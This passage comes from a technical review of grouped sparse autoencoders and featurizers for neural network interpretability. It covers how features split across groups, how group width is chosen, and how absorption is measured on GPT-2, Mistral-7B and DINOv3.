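The TopK autoencoder in this test also allowed negative latents, so ReLU does not explain its low score. The featurizers' score would reveal splitting by region, unlike the count in Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment. If two groups each handled half of a feature's inputs, the better group would miss about half of the feature's contributions. The featurizers' R² is above 0.9, so a single group must handle nearly all of the contributions, even though these featurizers have no nuclear-norm penalty.

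To repair SMixAE, Fel and colleagues removed LeakyReLU and selected experts separately for each input instead of across the batch. They made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much LeakyReLU mattered. They say Francel had already reported that SMixAE does poorly on this kind of data.

Fel and colleagues kept MFA's learned subspaces but replaced the weighted average with a sum. They selected the subspaces that best fit an activation and solved for all their coordinates together, in some cases after brief further training. The improvement from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that MFA had learned useful subspaces and that the main problem was how it combined them. The modified version no longer follows MFA's statistical model, and they present it only as a heuristic.

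The data follow the featurizers' assumption. Every input is a sum of independent features that lie in small subspaces, have equal average size and come without noise. A method built for such sums should do better than one built for separate regions, so the test gives little evidence about which assumption suits a real network. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best settings. The vanilla featurizer did best with four active groups, which is the true number of active features, and with 256 groups for 128 features. On a language model, nobody knows the true features well enough to choose the settings this way, and a much larger dictionary would leave more spare groups for features to split across.

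### What mixtures achieve on language models

Shafran and colleagues report much better results for MFA on real activations. In one comparison, they measured the share of each decomposition, weighted by length, that came from parts a judge found interpretable. This share averaged 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for published sparse autoencoders. But they tested the two methods differently. MFA's decomposition had only two parts, a centre and a local offset, and graduate students judged the offset from neighbouring examples. For the autoencoders, a language model judged whether each latent's published description matched the text, so an inaccurate description counted against the latent.

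They also tested whether MFA could locate a known variable, such as the continent of a city, well enough to change the model's answer. On Gemma-2-2B, MFA scored 85.7 per cent for continents, compared with 71.7 for a sparse autoencoder. The centres alone did equally well on this task. On multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the right answer, removing the local subspaces lowered the score from 80 to 39 per cent. For steering, moving activations towards an MFA centre worked better than adding a latent's direction in most settings, although prompting the model worked better still.

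These results are compatible with the low score on synthetic sums, because neither test depends on MFA's weighted average to separate features that occur together. The localisation test adds a supervised step that chooses which centres and directions to use, and the steering test uses one centre at a time.

MFA also divides broad concepts among several components. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 components, taken from the mixtures of about 8,000 components, with its three nearest neighbours. In 61 per cent of cases at least one neighbour shared the component's theme, and in 20 per cent all three did. One cluster, for instance, contained components for happiness, surprise and other emotions. A unit with several dimensions can therefore still cover only one region of a concept.

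### How to read a trained group

The length of a group's code indicates whether the feature is present and how strongly. Fel and colleagues display this length on an image as a single-colour heatmap, much as researchers display one latent of an ordinary autoencoder.

To find out which value the feature takes, they apply principal component analysis to the group's contributions W_g z_g on all inputs where the group is active. They then colour each image patch, using the first three coordinates as the amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar values of the feature have similar colours. In a group that responds to rabbit faces, the eyes and the nose get different colours. For a group that represents the months, the first two coordinates would form a ring, and the angle around it would give the month.

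A principal axis may not have a simple meaning. Shafran and colleagues label both ends of individual axes in MFA and find them interpretable, but when they evaluate a whole decomposition, they treat the local subspace as a unit. They look for what the examples nearest to an activation in that subspace share and the most distant ones lack. The same comparison would work for a group in an autoencoder, and rotating the group's perpendicular axes would not affect it.

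If a feature can take values near the origin, a short code may mean either that the feature is absent or that its value is small. The discs in Fel and colleagues' synthetic data include such values, as would a temperature feature that placed mild weather at zero. The feature's contribution is then so small that the gate may leave the group out even though the feature is present. A heatmap of lengths would look equally blank for mild weather and for text that does not mention temperature.

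## How many dimensions a group should have

A researcher has to choose the group width before training. Dalili and Mahdavi used groups of six latents for SASA on GPT-2 and eight on Mistral-7B. Reconstruction error doesn't help with this choice, because the width with the lowest error depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

Fel and colleagues fix the number of active groups, so wider groups supply more active coordinates, and explained variance rose with width throughout their runs. Dalili and Mahdavi fix L0, so wider groups mean fewer active groups. In their GPT-2 models with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 120, the CE score fell from 99.0 per cent at width 2 to 98.4 per cent at width 8. The first comparison favours the widest groups and the second the narrowest, regardless of how many dimensions the features have.

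If a group has fewer dimensions than a feature, the feature has to be split across several groups. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test with features of 1 to 16 dimensions, spanning a 16-dimensional feature took an average of 2.1 groups of width 8. Each input contained four features and SASA could activate only four groups, so a feature that needed two groups left too few for the others. The autoencoder explained 97.6 per cent of the variance within eight-dimensional features, but only 84.1 per cent within twelve-dimensional ones.

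A group that is too wide can hold several features. One six-dimensional group in the GPT-2 model responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind of word in its own region. This could be one broad feature for time, or several features that share the group because it has enough dimensions for them. A plot of distinct regions isn't enough to tell which, but Engels and colleagues found separate circles for days, months and years in the same model, which suggests several features.

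### Description length

Fel and colleagues compare widths by minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us transmit it in the fewest bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) had already applied this principle to sparse autoencoders.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit activations to a receiver, with an allowed squared error of δ in each dimension. If k of the G groups are active, the cost of one activation x in bits is

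$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(W)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which groups are active. Specifying 16 of 8,192 groups takes about 164 bits. If the groups have width 3, an ordinary autoencoder with the same total and active latent counts has 48 of 24,576 latents active, and specifying them takes about 497 bits. A group and a single latent each take about ten bits to specify, but the group provides three coordinates.

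The term L(z) is the cost of the coordinates inside the active groups:

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(\log_2\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta},\ 0\right)$$

Here p_g is the share of inputs on which group g is active, and σ²_gj is the variance of its code along its j-th principal axis. A coordinate whose variance is 16 times the allowed error costs two bits, and one whose variance is below the allowed error costs nothing. (In practice, Fel and colleagues use a smoothed version of this formula.)

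The residual r is the part of the activation that the groups leave unexplained. The same formula gives its description length, applied to the residual's variance in every direction. The total description length therefore includes whatever the autoencoder missed, so autoencoders with different reconstruction errors can be compared.

The last term is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary W once, divided by the number of inputs N that use it. For 8,192 groups of width 3 in a 768-dimensional space and 100 million inputs, it is about 2.5 bits per input.

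With the number of groups and the number of active groups fixed, giving each group more dimensions reduces the bits needed to encode the residual but increases the bits needed to encode the coordinates. The best number of dimensions per group minimizes the total.

The right number of dimensions also depends on how much error is allowed. To choose the error limit, Fel and colleagues rounded activations more and more coarsely and tested whether linear classifiers could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell below about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. They report their main results at an R² of 0.8.

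The number of bits the formula gives for the coordinates depends on the dimension of the subspace, not the dimension of the curve inside it. For a circle of radius 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 5.6 bits. A sender who knew that the points lay on a circle could divide it into 13 arcs and name one, which takes 3.7 bits and meets the same error limit.

### Latents that fire together

The 497-bit figure assumes that every set of 48 latents is equally likely, which can overstate how many bits an ordinary autoencoder needs. If its 24,576 latents always fired in the same groups of three, the sender could list the 8,192 triples once and then name 16 of them for each input. This would take 164 bits per input, the same as the grouped code.

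Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, treat this more generally. They measure the complexity of a set of active coefficients by its length in a code chosen beforehand, which can be shorter for sets that fit an expected structure. A grouped autoencoder has one such structure built in. An ordinary autoencoder may also learn some structure, but the formula doesn't account for it. Bhalla and colleagues used such learned structure to recover groups from a trained autoencoder for Llama. The difference is therefore probably smaller than 333 bits, though nobody knows by how much. A fairer comparison would, for both codes, fit a model of which units fire together and include the bits needed to describe that model.

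Fel and colleagues avoid this problem in their main measurements by comparing widths at the same total number of groups and the same number of active groups. With 16 of 8,192 groups active, the first term is 164 bits at every width, so any saving from wider groups must come from a smaller residual. But this comparison has a different weakness, because a dictionary of width 3 has three times as many latents as an ordinary dictionary of width 1, and the dictionary term adds very little for them.

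### The best width for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues applied the criterion to DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. The version they used divides an image into patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers. They trained their three featurizers on the final layer, with widths from 1 to 32, 4,096 to 32,768 groups, and 8 to 64 active groups. After they excluded the largest combinations, 96 runs remained for each design.

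The Grassmannian featurizer gave the shortest descriptions at widths of 2 to 4, and the best width fell as the number of groups rose. Part of this trend could come from the choice of runs, because the limit on dictionary size ruled out widths above 4 for the models with 32,768 groups.

For the vanilla featurizer, the best width was between 1 and 3, so in some settings single directions did as well as any group. Fel and colleagues suggest that its less constrained decoder can already spread a feature over several units. The group lasso featurizer worked with wider groups than the others, but left a residual that took more bits to encode. Because the minima were shallow and the grid was coarse, Fel and colleagues trust the general finding that moderate widths work best more than any particular number.

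### How many dimensions the groups use

Some of a group's dimensions may go unused. To measure this, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of each group's codes, which is the codes' total variance divided by their variance in the direction where they vary most. Codes along a line have a stable rank of 1, and codes spread evenly around a circle have a stable rank of 2.

The mean stable rank levelled off near 3, even when groups had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are roughly three-dimensional on average. They add that this may reflect the spatial nature of visual tasks, so the number may not hold for language models. Representing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, took about six dimensions.

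A mean stable rank of 3 could come from very different groups. If half the groups had a stable rank of 1 and half had 5, the mean would be 3, but a width of 3 would suit neither half. A group of three unrelated one-dimensional features can also have a stable rank of 3.

The result also depends on the measure. Stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates, even if the group uses many weaker ones. Fel and colleagues also report a rank based on entropy, which gives more weight to the weaker directions. At width 16, this rank was about ten dimensions (60 to 66 per cent of the width) for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers, and just under three (17 per cent) for the group lasso featurizer.

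The two measures can give very different ranks for the same group without either being wrong. If one direction carried 30 per cent of the variance and 15 others shared the rest equally, the stable rank would be 3.3 and the entropy-based rank 12.3. The weaker directions may carry real detail about the feature, or they may pick up interference from other features. Neither measure shows which, so the stable rank alone is weak evidence that three dimensions are enough.

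### Starting wide and reducing the rank

Another approach is to make every group wide and let training remove unneeded dimensions, which is the purpose of SASA's nuclear-norm penalty. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test with groups of width 10, the penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. Without the penalty, a group's rank gives almost no information about the dimension of its feature. The penalty increases the difference in rank between the two kinds of group from 1.0 to 3.7, but the rank still greatly overestimates the dimension of one-dimensional features.

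This may be because the nuclear norm does not discourage merging. Perpendicular lines, like the two axes of the month circle, have the same total nuclear norm whether or not they share a group. If a group matched to a one-dimensional feature also contains parts of other features, moving those parts elsewhere would not necessarily lower the penalty. A stronger penalty would remove more weak directions, but it would also shrink the real features.

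### Changing the width on GPT-2

On GPT-2, narrower groups at first appear clearly worse. Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours, for absorption, the extent to which other units represent a family where its main units fall short. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, cutting the group width from 6 to 2 raised mean family absorption from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. Absorption for the first letters of words rose only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent.

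But this change also tripled the number of active groups, from 20 to 60, because L0 stayed the same. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained smaller dictionaries, with 12,288 latents, at several widths and L0 values. Arranging those results by the number of active groups separates the two effects:

| Active groups | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.3% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 29.2% | 36.0% | 50.5% |
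| 60 | 51.4% | 57.4% | |

Family absorption rises with the number of active groups at every width. For the same number of active groups, width 2 does better than width 4 in all three rows, while width 8 is best in one row and worst in another. The results are noisy, with standard deviations of up to eight points between training runs at width 6.

The ablation supports using fewer, wider groups when the number of active latents is fixed. But much of the improvement may come from activating fewer groups, so the ablation does not show that width itself reduces absorption.

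### Why mixed widths failed

If features have different dimensions, the obvious solution is to give the groups different widths. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried this in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using synthetic data with 64 line segments and 64 curved features, four of which were present in each input. Their standard Grassmannian featurizer had 256 groups of width 3, and some groups each represented up to three unrelated segments.

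This kind of merging does not make reconstruction worse. A three-dimensional group can reproduce three segments exactly, and when two of them occur together, it needs only one of the four active places. But a reader can no longer tell from the group's length which of the three features is present.

Jerpelea and Ananthram replaced the uniform groups with 128 groups of width 1, 38 of width 2 and 90 of width 3. They hoped the narrow groups would capture the segments and the wider ones would capture the curved features. None of the four selection rules they tried worked.

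Keeping the groups with the longest codes selected three-dimensional groups too often. If a wide group's subspace contains a segment's direction, the group's code is always at least as long as that of a one-dimensional group along the same direction, and interference from other features makes it longer still. Most segments ended up in wide groups, and the curved features were poorly recovered.

**Dividing a group's length by √b**, where b is its number of dimensions, corrects for the greater length of noise in wide groups, much like Yuan and Lin's adjustment in the group lasso. But it produced the opposite bias, in favor of narrow groups. Suppose a feature traces a circle of radius 1. A two-dimensional group containing it always scores 1/√2. When the feature is at angle θ, two one-dimensional groups along perpendicular axes score |cos θ| and |sin θ|, and the larger of these is always at least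 1/√2. One of the narrow groups therefore always scores at least as high as the wide one, even though it can't reconstruct the circle alone.

**Subtracting λb from the length.** Jerpelea and Ananthram based this rule on description length and tuned λ, but it failed in a similar way. On the same circle with λ = 0.1, the two-dimensional group scores 0.8. A one-dimensional group scores higher within about 26 degrees of either end of its axis, so the two narrow groups would score highest on 57 per cent of the circle. A smaller λ reduces this share but also brings back the advantage of wide groups for segments.

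With JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active groups, each group has to pass a threshold rather than compete for a fixed number of places. This also failed, so competition between groups of different widths probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that the mixed dictionary would have a lower loss than the uniform one if every feature were in a suitable group. In their account, training can't reach that arrangement because features attach to groups in the first few passes through the data. Gradient descent doesn't move a feature to a better group later, because doing so would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

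## Why grouped autoencoders can still split features

A group penalty is the same whether one group handles all of a feature's inputs or several groups divide them, so only experiments can show how often features split. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* (Engels, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an early attempt that ran into splitting at once. Engels worked on it with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann in the summer of 2024, soon after his first-author paper on calendar circles. They wanted an autoencoder that would find such circles directly, without clustering latents afterwards.

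### Pairs of latents on 1,600 circles

The three researchers started with synthetic data, placing 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Each circle had the form a cos θ + b sin θ for two random unit vectors a and b. (Random vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular, so the shapes are actually ellipses.) Each circle was present in an input with probability 1/100, so an input contained 16 circles on average. The input was the sum of one random point from each circle present.

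In ordinary autoencoders with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, the decoder directions lay almost entirely within the circles' planes. But the autoencoders recovered only about half of the variance, and the larger one tiled each plane with about twice as many directions. The data make this kind of tiling more likely because a circle always has the same strength when it is present. Michaud and colleagues found that tiling levelled off at about two latents per dimension when the strength varied.

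The researchers then trained a grouped autoencoder with two latents per group and the 2,1 norm as its penalty. As intended, the two latents in a group lay in the plane of the same circle. However, both usually learned the same direction, and several groups covered each circle, much as several latents had before.

### Why duplicate directions lower the penalty

Suppose a group of two latents has to contribute a vector of length 1 in some direction. If only one latent points that way, the code is (1, 0), which has length 1. If both do, each needs a value of only 0.5, and the code (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty is 29 per cent lower.

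A group with duplicate directions covers only one line, so a circle needs more groups. The total loss can still be lower, because duplicates reduce the penalty. For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, a perpendicular pair that allows negative latents has a loss of 0.095 at every angle, as in the earlier example. A duplicate pair has a loss of 0.068 at its own direction. Eight duplicate pairs spaced evenly around the circle have an average loss of 0.091, even if only the nearest pair is active on each input, so the penalty favours splitting the circle across them.

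Engels and his collaborators cured the duplication with another loss term, which for each pair of directions in a group is

$$\max(w_1 \cdot w_2,\ 0)$$

The penalty term equals 1 for duplicate directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and adding it made the directions in each group perpendicular. But the term compares directions only within a group, so two groups can each hold a perpendicular pair in the same plane without being penalized. The researchers never really solved the problem of several groups representing the same circle.

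The design probably caused part of that problem. Engels says that a grouped autoencoder, like an ordinary one, needs at least four latents to represent one of these circles, which implies that his latents could not be negative. Two non-negative latents cover only a cone, so with groups of two, every circle needs at least two groups.

The data were also unusually crowded, because the 1,600 planes have 3,200 dimensions in total, 16 times as many as the space that contains them. If an encoder projects the input onto each circle's plane, interference from the 16 circles present makes about three absent circles look at least as strong as one that is present. That would make it hard to select the right groups even if training had found them.

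In another test, Engels trained a grouped autoencoder on synthetic data, shuffled the learned vectors among the groups, and resumed training. The autoencoder could not rearrange them into the correct groups. The loss is lower when two related latents share a group, but training does not bring them together if they start in different groups. To move to another group, a latent has to turn away from the direction it already represents, which makes the reconstruction worse until the move is complete.

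### The same method on GPT-2

The researchers next trained grouped autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. At the same sparsity, these had slightly higher explained variance and CE scores than an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, which was a weak baseline by then. The two latents in a group often fired on the same tokens, but the penalty encourages this, so it doesn't show that the groups match features of the network. Engels looked at the planes of individual groups and found some that were fairly interpretable but had no striking multi-dimensional structure.

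For a more direct test, he collected sentences ending in the name of a month, took the 25 latents that responded most, and reconstructed the activations from these alone. With both the grouped and the ordinary autoencoder, the months formed a circle in the third and fourth principal components. Ordinary latents mostly fired on a single month, while many grouped latents fired on several neighbouring months, so the grouped autoencoder may have been learning more of the plane containing the circle.

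Even so, both autoencoders needed many latents to span it. About half of the 25 grouped latents had their partner among the 25, so the 25 came from roughly 19 groups. Engels fixed the number of latents in advance, so this doesn't measure how many groups the months required, but a single group clearly did not hold them.

The researchers also tried versions that keep the k strongest groups (TopK) or use a separate gate to decide which groups are active. Neither improved explained variance as the penalty had, and TopK seemed to work especially badly. They did not investigate why. However, the later designs that report better results mostly select groups by TopK.

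### Attempts to learn the groups

Fixed pairs of latents don't suit features with different numbers of dimensions well, and most features may not need a group. A latent might also belong to several groups, for instance if weekdays form a circle in two dimensions and another pattern in other dimensions. The researchers therefore considered letting training determine which latents belong together.

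The simplest idea, which the researchers never tried, was to periodically reassign latents to groups based on how often they fire together. Brinkmann proposed arranging the latents in a fixed order and treating any unbroken run of active latents as a group. Engels recalls trying this without much success.

Engels worked on a "group space", in which training adjusts the position of each item. Items that occur together attract each other, and other items repel each other until they are a set distance apart. He tested it on a simple table of 100 items, without an autoencoder. The right pairs formed when only one pair occurred at a time. They also formed when each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, but unrelated pairs sometimes occurred together by chance and attracted each other, which drew all the points into a ring. In a language model, many unrelated features are active on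 every token, so this would happen constantly.

Engels is unsure how to measure success. When two latents with related meanings share a group, they may represent one two-dimensional feature or two correlated one-dimensional features, and researchers have only a few known circles to check against. He also suspects that a network may contain far more multi-dimensional structures than concepts. For example, a dictionary with one latent per token perfectly reconstructs a model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) using one active latent at a time. But the tokens can form many more curves and circles than there are tokens, and it isn't obvious that each one should have its own group.

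### Known features that split in two

Jerpelea and Ananthram avoided the measurement problem by returning to synthetic data, and they removed the obvious handicaps of the earlier design. Their Grassmannian featurizer allows negative latents, and its groups of width 3 are as wide as the largest feature. They reused the data from their mixed-width test, where each input contains four of 128 features, and the featurizer activates four of its 256 groups. Like Fel and colleagues, they scored each feature by how much of its contribution the best-matching group reconstructed.

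Ten training runs of the featurizer differed only in their random seed. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always fit into one group each. Other shapes, such as circles, discs and Swiss rolls, did so only in some runs. In each run, a feature either reached an R² of 0.8 with one or two groups or failed to reach it with eight. Every feature fit into a single group in at least one run, so none was too complicated for the design, and whether a feature split depended on the random seed.

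When a feature split in two, the groups usually took different axes of it rather than tiling it. For the circle of months, one group would hold the January–July axis and the other the April–October axis. A limit on active groups should discourage this kind of split, since representing most dates requires both groups.

However, the limit is weaker than it looks. If only the group with the longer code fires on each date, the best single group has an R² of 0.41, but the two groups together still recover 82 per cent of the circle's variance. Keeping the circle in one group would recover the remaining 18 per cent, which may not be enough to undo an existing split.

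Jerpelea and Ananthram checked whether the number of groups caused the splitting. Features still split with 128, 256 and 512 groups. With 128, there was exactly one group for each feature, so splitting one feature left another without a group of its own. Because features split even then, spare groups are not the cause.

Performance fell as the number of active groups, k, rose from 4 to 6 to 8, and at k = 8 every feature split across several groups. This makes sense because with eight active groups and four features, each feature can use two groups on every input and lose nothing. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same tendency in ordinary autoencoders. On a real network, a fixed k will be too high for some inputs even if it is right on average.

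### How the pairs form

To see where the splits come from, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of groups through training. Their measure of overlap was the squared size of the product of the two groups' direction matrices,

$$\|W_A^\top W_B\|_F^2$$

which is 0 for perpendicular groups and 3 for identical groups of width 3. Around the third pass through the data, both groups began to respond to the same feature, and their overlap rose to about 0.3, twice the level for random pairs. Then the groups moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

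They suggest an explanation, which they call a guess. Early in training, several groups learn the directions in which a feature varies most, so two groups can come to represent the same feature while still differing somewhat. Each group receives a training signal only from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other. Once the two groups have separated, each covers variation that the other misses, so removing either would raise the loss, and gradient descent keeps both.

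It is unclear why training splits a feature between two groups despite the limit on active groups. Two groups that hold different axes reconstruct the feature best when both are active, but with four active groups for four features, using two on one feature leaves too few for the others. The paired groups fired together more often than chance, but not very often. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tested the auxiliary loss for dead groups and gradual changes to k during training, and found that neither contributed much to the splitting.

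Their account fits Engels's shuffling experiment, in which training also got stuck in a bad grouping. In both cases a better arrangement exists, but the loss would have to rise before training could reach it.

### Regrouping compared with training in groups

If grouped training still splits features, an ordinary autoencoder whose latents are grouped afterwards might work just as well. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the two approaches with the same number of parameters. They trained an ordinary autoencoder with 12 active latents, the same number as in four groups of three, and then sorted its latents into candidate features using two methods based on how the latents fire. The better method used partial correlations, which are closely related to the Ising couplings of Bhalla and colleagues.

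They ran the comparison on two datasets, one in which features occurred independently and one in which some tended to occur together. The scores are the mean R² over features:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Regrouping by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Regrouping by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Groups during training | 0.77 | 0.77 |

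On independent features, the better regrouping method closes about 70 per cent of the gap between raw latents and trained groups, so most of the benefit of groups on this dataset was available without changing the training objective. Raw latents are also a weak baseline, because a single latent cannot reconstruct a curved feature.

When features are correlated, methods that detect latents firing together can treat two features that often coincide as one, and ValuePCA loses nearly all of its advantage. Partial correlation loses less because it discounts indirect links. The grouped featurizer scores the same on both datasets, and its features split in similar ways, which suggests that correlations don't cause the splitting. Since features in language surely occur together, the second column is more relevant.

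The score of 0.77 is lower than the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported for their three featurizers on very similar data. Jerpelea and Ananthram do not explain the difference. Their featurizer lacks the learned scale that Fel and colleagues include, and Fel and colleagues report each method at its best settings, so either could contribute to the gap. Until someone reproduces both results with one set of code, it is hard to say how common splitting is even on synthetic data.

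### Tournament Top-K

The history of the pairs suggested a remedy. If two groups overlap while they compete for a feature, the selection rule can make them compete directly until one represents the whole feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram call their version Tournament Top-K. It measures overlap with a quantity Ω that counts only the directions a group uses, so Ω is on a different scale from the measure above.

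Training proceeds as usual for about 16 passes through the data, so that the groups have time to specialise. After that, the rule works as follows for each input:

1. Sort the groups by the length of their codes and go through them from longest to shortest.
2. If the next group has an overlap Ω above 0.1 with a group already accepted, skip it and record a win for the accepted group. Otherwise accept it.
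3. Stop when k groups have been accepted.
4. If the overlap between two groups ever rises above 0.5, the one with more wins becomes the permanent winner. Whenever the two meet again, keep the winner and exclude the other, even if the other has the longer code.

Suppose groups A and B mostly hold the January–July and April–October axes, but overlap enough to trigger the rule. On a date in February, A has the longer code, so the rule skips B. A must reconstruct the date alone, and training pushes it towards the April–October axis. On a date in late March, B has the longer code, and training pushes it towards the January–July axis. Both groups come to resemble the full plane, and their overlap rises past 0.5. The rule then assigns the circle to whichever group has had the longer code more often, and the other can learn something else.

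A single threshold would not work, because many pairs overlap early on and later come to represent different features without intervention. Jerpelea and Ananthram say that the threshold of 0.1 catches true splits only about a third of the time. A mistake at this threshold does little harm, since the decision applies to one input and can change on the next. Groups that represent different features would not be expected to grow more alike, and they stop triggering the rule as they move apart. In ordinary training, pairs did not reach an overlap of 0.5, so crossing it is a sign that the competition has pushed two groups onto the same feature.

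On the correlated dataset, the method raised both the share of well-recovered features, from 0.77 to 0.90, and the mean R². (The 0.77 share matches the mean R² in the table only by coincidence.) These gains are the clearest evidence so far that a selection rule can reduce splitting. But Jerpelea and Ananthram designed the thresholds by watching groups on this kind of data, and they report no test of the method on a real network.

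A language model could cause problems that the synthetic data do not. Two distinct features, such as a general one for months and a specific one for May, may share some directions and still need to be active together. If their groups overlap by more than 0.1, the rule drops one of them, which would produce something close to absorption.

### Splitting in real vision models

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used groups of width 3 and activated 64 groups per input, the best setting they found. On artificial images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency or shape, they found groups dedicated to each property. They then removed or inserted groups on labelled photographs to see what the groups control. These changes had the expected effects, but most features were spread over several groups, and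 they had to remove quite a few at once to see a clear change.

They describe these experiments only briefly and don't report the number of groups per feature, but the result shows that splitting also occurs outside synthetic data. The limit of 64 active groups may contribute, since a high k strongly increased splitting in the synthetic tests, although an image patch might well contain that many features.

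The same paper extends groups to a crosscoder that learns one dictionary for two models. It finds that a group can hold a feature of one model and an unrelated feature of the other unless some groups are reserved for each model.

### Why later designs report better results

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on the same layer of GPT-2 that Engels had used, and on Mistral-7B. Months remain spread over several groups in Mistral, but less so than over ordinary latents. They found eight groups that responded to the names of months, and two of these carried 67 per cent of the eight groups' total activity. In the dominant group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring. Engels found nothing so tidy. The designs differ in several ways at once:

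| | Engels's pairs | SASA | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group width | 2 | 6 or 8 | 3 |
| Negative latents | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Selection | 2,1 penalty | Longest groups | Longest groups |
| Directions within a group | Penalty on similar directions | Any angles | Perpendicular |
| Term against two groups sharing a feature | None | Nuclear norm | None, or Tournament Top-K |

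Grouped autoencoders most likely still split features because their groups are too narrow. GPT-2's weekday circle is offset from the origin and spans about three dimensions, so a two-dimensional group cannot represent all of it, however well it is trained. Dalili and Mahdavi tested narrower groups, but they also changed the number of active groups, so their test does not isolate the effect of width.

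Allowing negative latents probably helps too, since two nonnegative latents cannot cover even a circle centred on the origin. The closest thing to a test is the repair of SMixAE by Fel and colleagues, but it also changed the selection rule, so it does not isolate the effect of negative latents.

The choice between a sparsity penalty and a fixed number of active groups seems less important. Fel and colleagues' group lasso featurizer, which penalises the 2,1 norm, recovered synthetic features about as well as their TopK designs. Engels's poor results with TopK may have come from a practical problem such as groups that stopped firing. The later designs use auxiliary losses or careful initialisation to prevent this, but his post mentions neither.

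Of these differences, only SASA's nuclear norm has a proof, and that proof covers a single feature with one active group. The penalty also does not discourage a split by axes, the kind Jerpelea and Ananthram observed. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic data, but they measured the rank of the groups, not how many groups shared a feature. Nobody has yet trained SASA on a language model with and without the nuclear norm and counted the groups that each known circle occupies.

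## Measured gains and costs on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi made the main measurements of group sparsity on language models. They counted the groups that respond to months in Mistral-7B and compared SASA with ordinary autoencoders on reconstruction, absorption and interpretability.

In their most controlled comparison, they trained SASA, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using three random seeds for each design. Each autoencoder had 24,576 decoder directions and an L0 of 120, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. SASA's directions were split into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

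The match is not quite exact. Dalili and Mahdavi normalised the inputs for SASA and raised its learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, but did neither for the other three designs. None of their ablations covers these differences.

### Absorption of letters and concept families

Chanin and colleagues introduced the first-letter test, which uses prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, a sparse classifier picks up to ten latents that best detect it, called the main latents. A second classifier, trained directly on the activations, finds the direction along which GPT-2 stores the letter. The test compares how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along that direction.

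Full absorption is the share of words on which none of the main latents fire while another latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the letter's component. It was 8.7 per cent for SASA and 21.4 per cent for BatchTopK, the best of the other designs. Mean absorption also counts words on which the main latents fire too weakly and up to three others make up much of the difference. It was 11.3 per cent for SASA and 21.7 per cent for TopK, the best of the other designs on this measure.

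This test scores individual latents for SASA too, so it doesn't directly favour larger units. But the definition of "silent" may favour SASA, because the latents in a group switch on together and are almost never zero while the group is active. The mean score depends less on that definition.

Dalili and Mahdavi then extended the test to ten families of words: weekdays, months, seasons, colours, numbers, directions, countries, US cities, languages and animals. They used natural text instead of spelling prompts and looked for the direction that separates a family's words from other tokens. Mean family absorption was 23.9 per cent for SASA and 46.4 per cent for Matryoshka, the next lowest.

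In the family test, a unit is a whole group for SASA and a single latent for the other designs. Scoring whole groups makes sense because the axes inside a group are arbitrary, but it also gives each SASA unit six directions instead of one. Suppose an ordinary autoencoder represents months with three latents, and the classifier uses only two because the third barely improves detection. The third latent can then count as absorbing the feature. If the same three directions belonged to one group, they would form a single main unit, and none of them could count as absorbing the feature.

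Some of the gain may therefore come from how a unit is defined and not from training in groups. To separate the two, one could group the latents of an ordinary autoencoder after training and score those groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that this kind of grouping recovered much of the benefit on synthetic data, but Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison doesn't include it.

### Predicting the member of a family

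A group that responds to every weekday is more useful if its code also identifies the day. To test whether the code does this, Dalili and Mahdavi took the SASA group that best detected each family and trained a linear classifier to predict the member, such as Tuesday, from the group's six latents. The classifier could use up to six latents from each of the other designs. On held-out text, it was 86.2 per cent accurate with SASA and 68.9 per cent with BatchTopK, the best of the others. With 24 latents, or four SASA groups, the gap narrowed, and the accuracies were 94.8 and 86.7 per cent.

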